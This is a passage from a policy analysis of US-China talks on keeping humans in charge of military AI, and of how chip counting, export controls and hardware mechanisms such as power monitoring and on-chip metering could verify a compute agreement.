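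Bessent made the broadest claim, telling CNBC the next day that the presidents had agreed humans should be involved in "any military decisions" that AI makes. In the same sentence he said AI should not be autonomous for "major military actions", a much narrower limit. A drone that picks its own target might violate the first limit but not the second. Voice of America reported that no written statement released after the talks included the agreement. Udinmwen (2026), in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, notes that neither side has explained how it would work.

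American pressure has not stopped these talks. BIS issued its rule on foreign data centres three days before the Shenzhen meeting, and the presidents still met. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reports Bessent's view that competition would not affect the military understanding. The Cold War offers some support for this view. Western governments restricted technology sales to the Soviet bloc from 1949, yet Washington and Moscow set up a hotline in 1963 and signed nuclear arms treaties in 1972 and 1987.

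Talks can stop quickly, as they did in July 2024, when China suspended arms-control consultations with the United States over American arms sales to Taiwan. An agreement on AI would also need a way to check what happens inside data centres, whereas the Cold War treaties limited missiles that each side could count from satellites.

### What chips could verify

Inspectors could check compliance with an agreement by counting chips, for the same reasons that export controls target them. Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues (2025), in *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance*, propose a worldwide register of advanced chips, identity checks on buyers, and hardware that stops a training run at an agreed limit. Export controls already provide some of the groundwork, such as sales records and licences, and would add chip location checks if Congress passes the defence bill.

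The count of chips would have to be fairly exact. If an agreement banned training runs of 10²⁶ operations, inspectors would need to be sure that nobody had hidden the roughly 16,000 H100s that could complete one in seven months. The median estimate of chips smuggled into China in 2024 is 140,000, nearly nine times that number. Better enforcement against smuggling would therefore help a later agreement as well as the present controls.

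Location checks can't show what a chip is doing. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, rates 20 mechanisms that governments could use, including these five for monitoring:

| Method | What it could show | Main weakness | Readiness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cloud billing records | How many chips a customer used, and for how long | Misses privately owned data centres | Available now |
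| Classifying workloads | Whether a job looks like AI training | Untested against deliberate disguise | Available now if the operator cooperates |
| Customer identity checks | Who is renting | Customers can split work between providers | Near term |
| Power monitoring | Whether a large cluster is running | Cannot tell AI from other heavy computing | Available now for rough detection |
| Metering on the chip | How many operations it has performed | No working prototype | Needs research |

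Power monitoring detects large AI projects much better than small ones. Training BLOOM, an open model released in 2022, used an average of about 150 kilowatts. A cluster of 100,000 modern chips needs roughly a thousand times as much power and is very hard to hide. Workload classifiers have identified AI training with 95 percent accuracy, but only on computers whose owners were not trying to evade detection.

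An agreement between rivals would benefit most from a meter on the chip itself. Nvidia's H100 already counts its operations, but engineers designed the counters for finding faults, and Ansari considers them the weakest option against someone determined to cheat. A purpose-built design would add 10,000 small security blocks, each with fewer than 40,000 transistors, or at most 0.5 percent of the H100's 80 billion in total. The design would take 18 months to four years to develop and another four years to spread widely. If work began now, the meters would be in general use between 2032 and 2034.

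By then China may be making most of its own AI chips, and American export law would give inspectors no power over them. Ansari warns that a few companies' dominance of chip production could end at about the time the meters are ready. Controls that push China towards self-sufficiency may end it sooner.

China also has reasons to distrust the checks, as its regulator's complaint about alleged backdoors in Nvidia's chips showed. Anyone who gained control of a meter designed to halt a chip at an agreed limit could use it to halt the chip at any time. After Washington made Anthropic withdraw two models in a single evening, Beijing would want proof that no American official could shut down its data centres. Beijing would also distrust any system that inspected Chinese chips but not American ones.

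A reciprocal system would be easier for China to accept but harder for the United States. Inspectors who could confirm that OpenAI was obeying a limit might also learn how it trains its models, and Arnold notes that such monitoring comes close to industrial espionage. Ansari suggests aiming for hardware that reveals tampering, as nuclear inspectors' seals do, since no chip can resist every attack by a state. Both countries would still have to trust the design, which probably means letting their engineers examine it together. Under current export rules, an American company would need a licence to show a Chinese engineer the unpublished design of an advanced AI chip.
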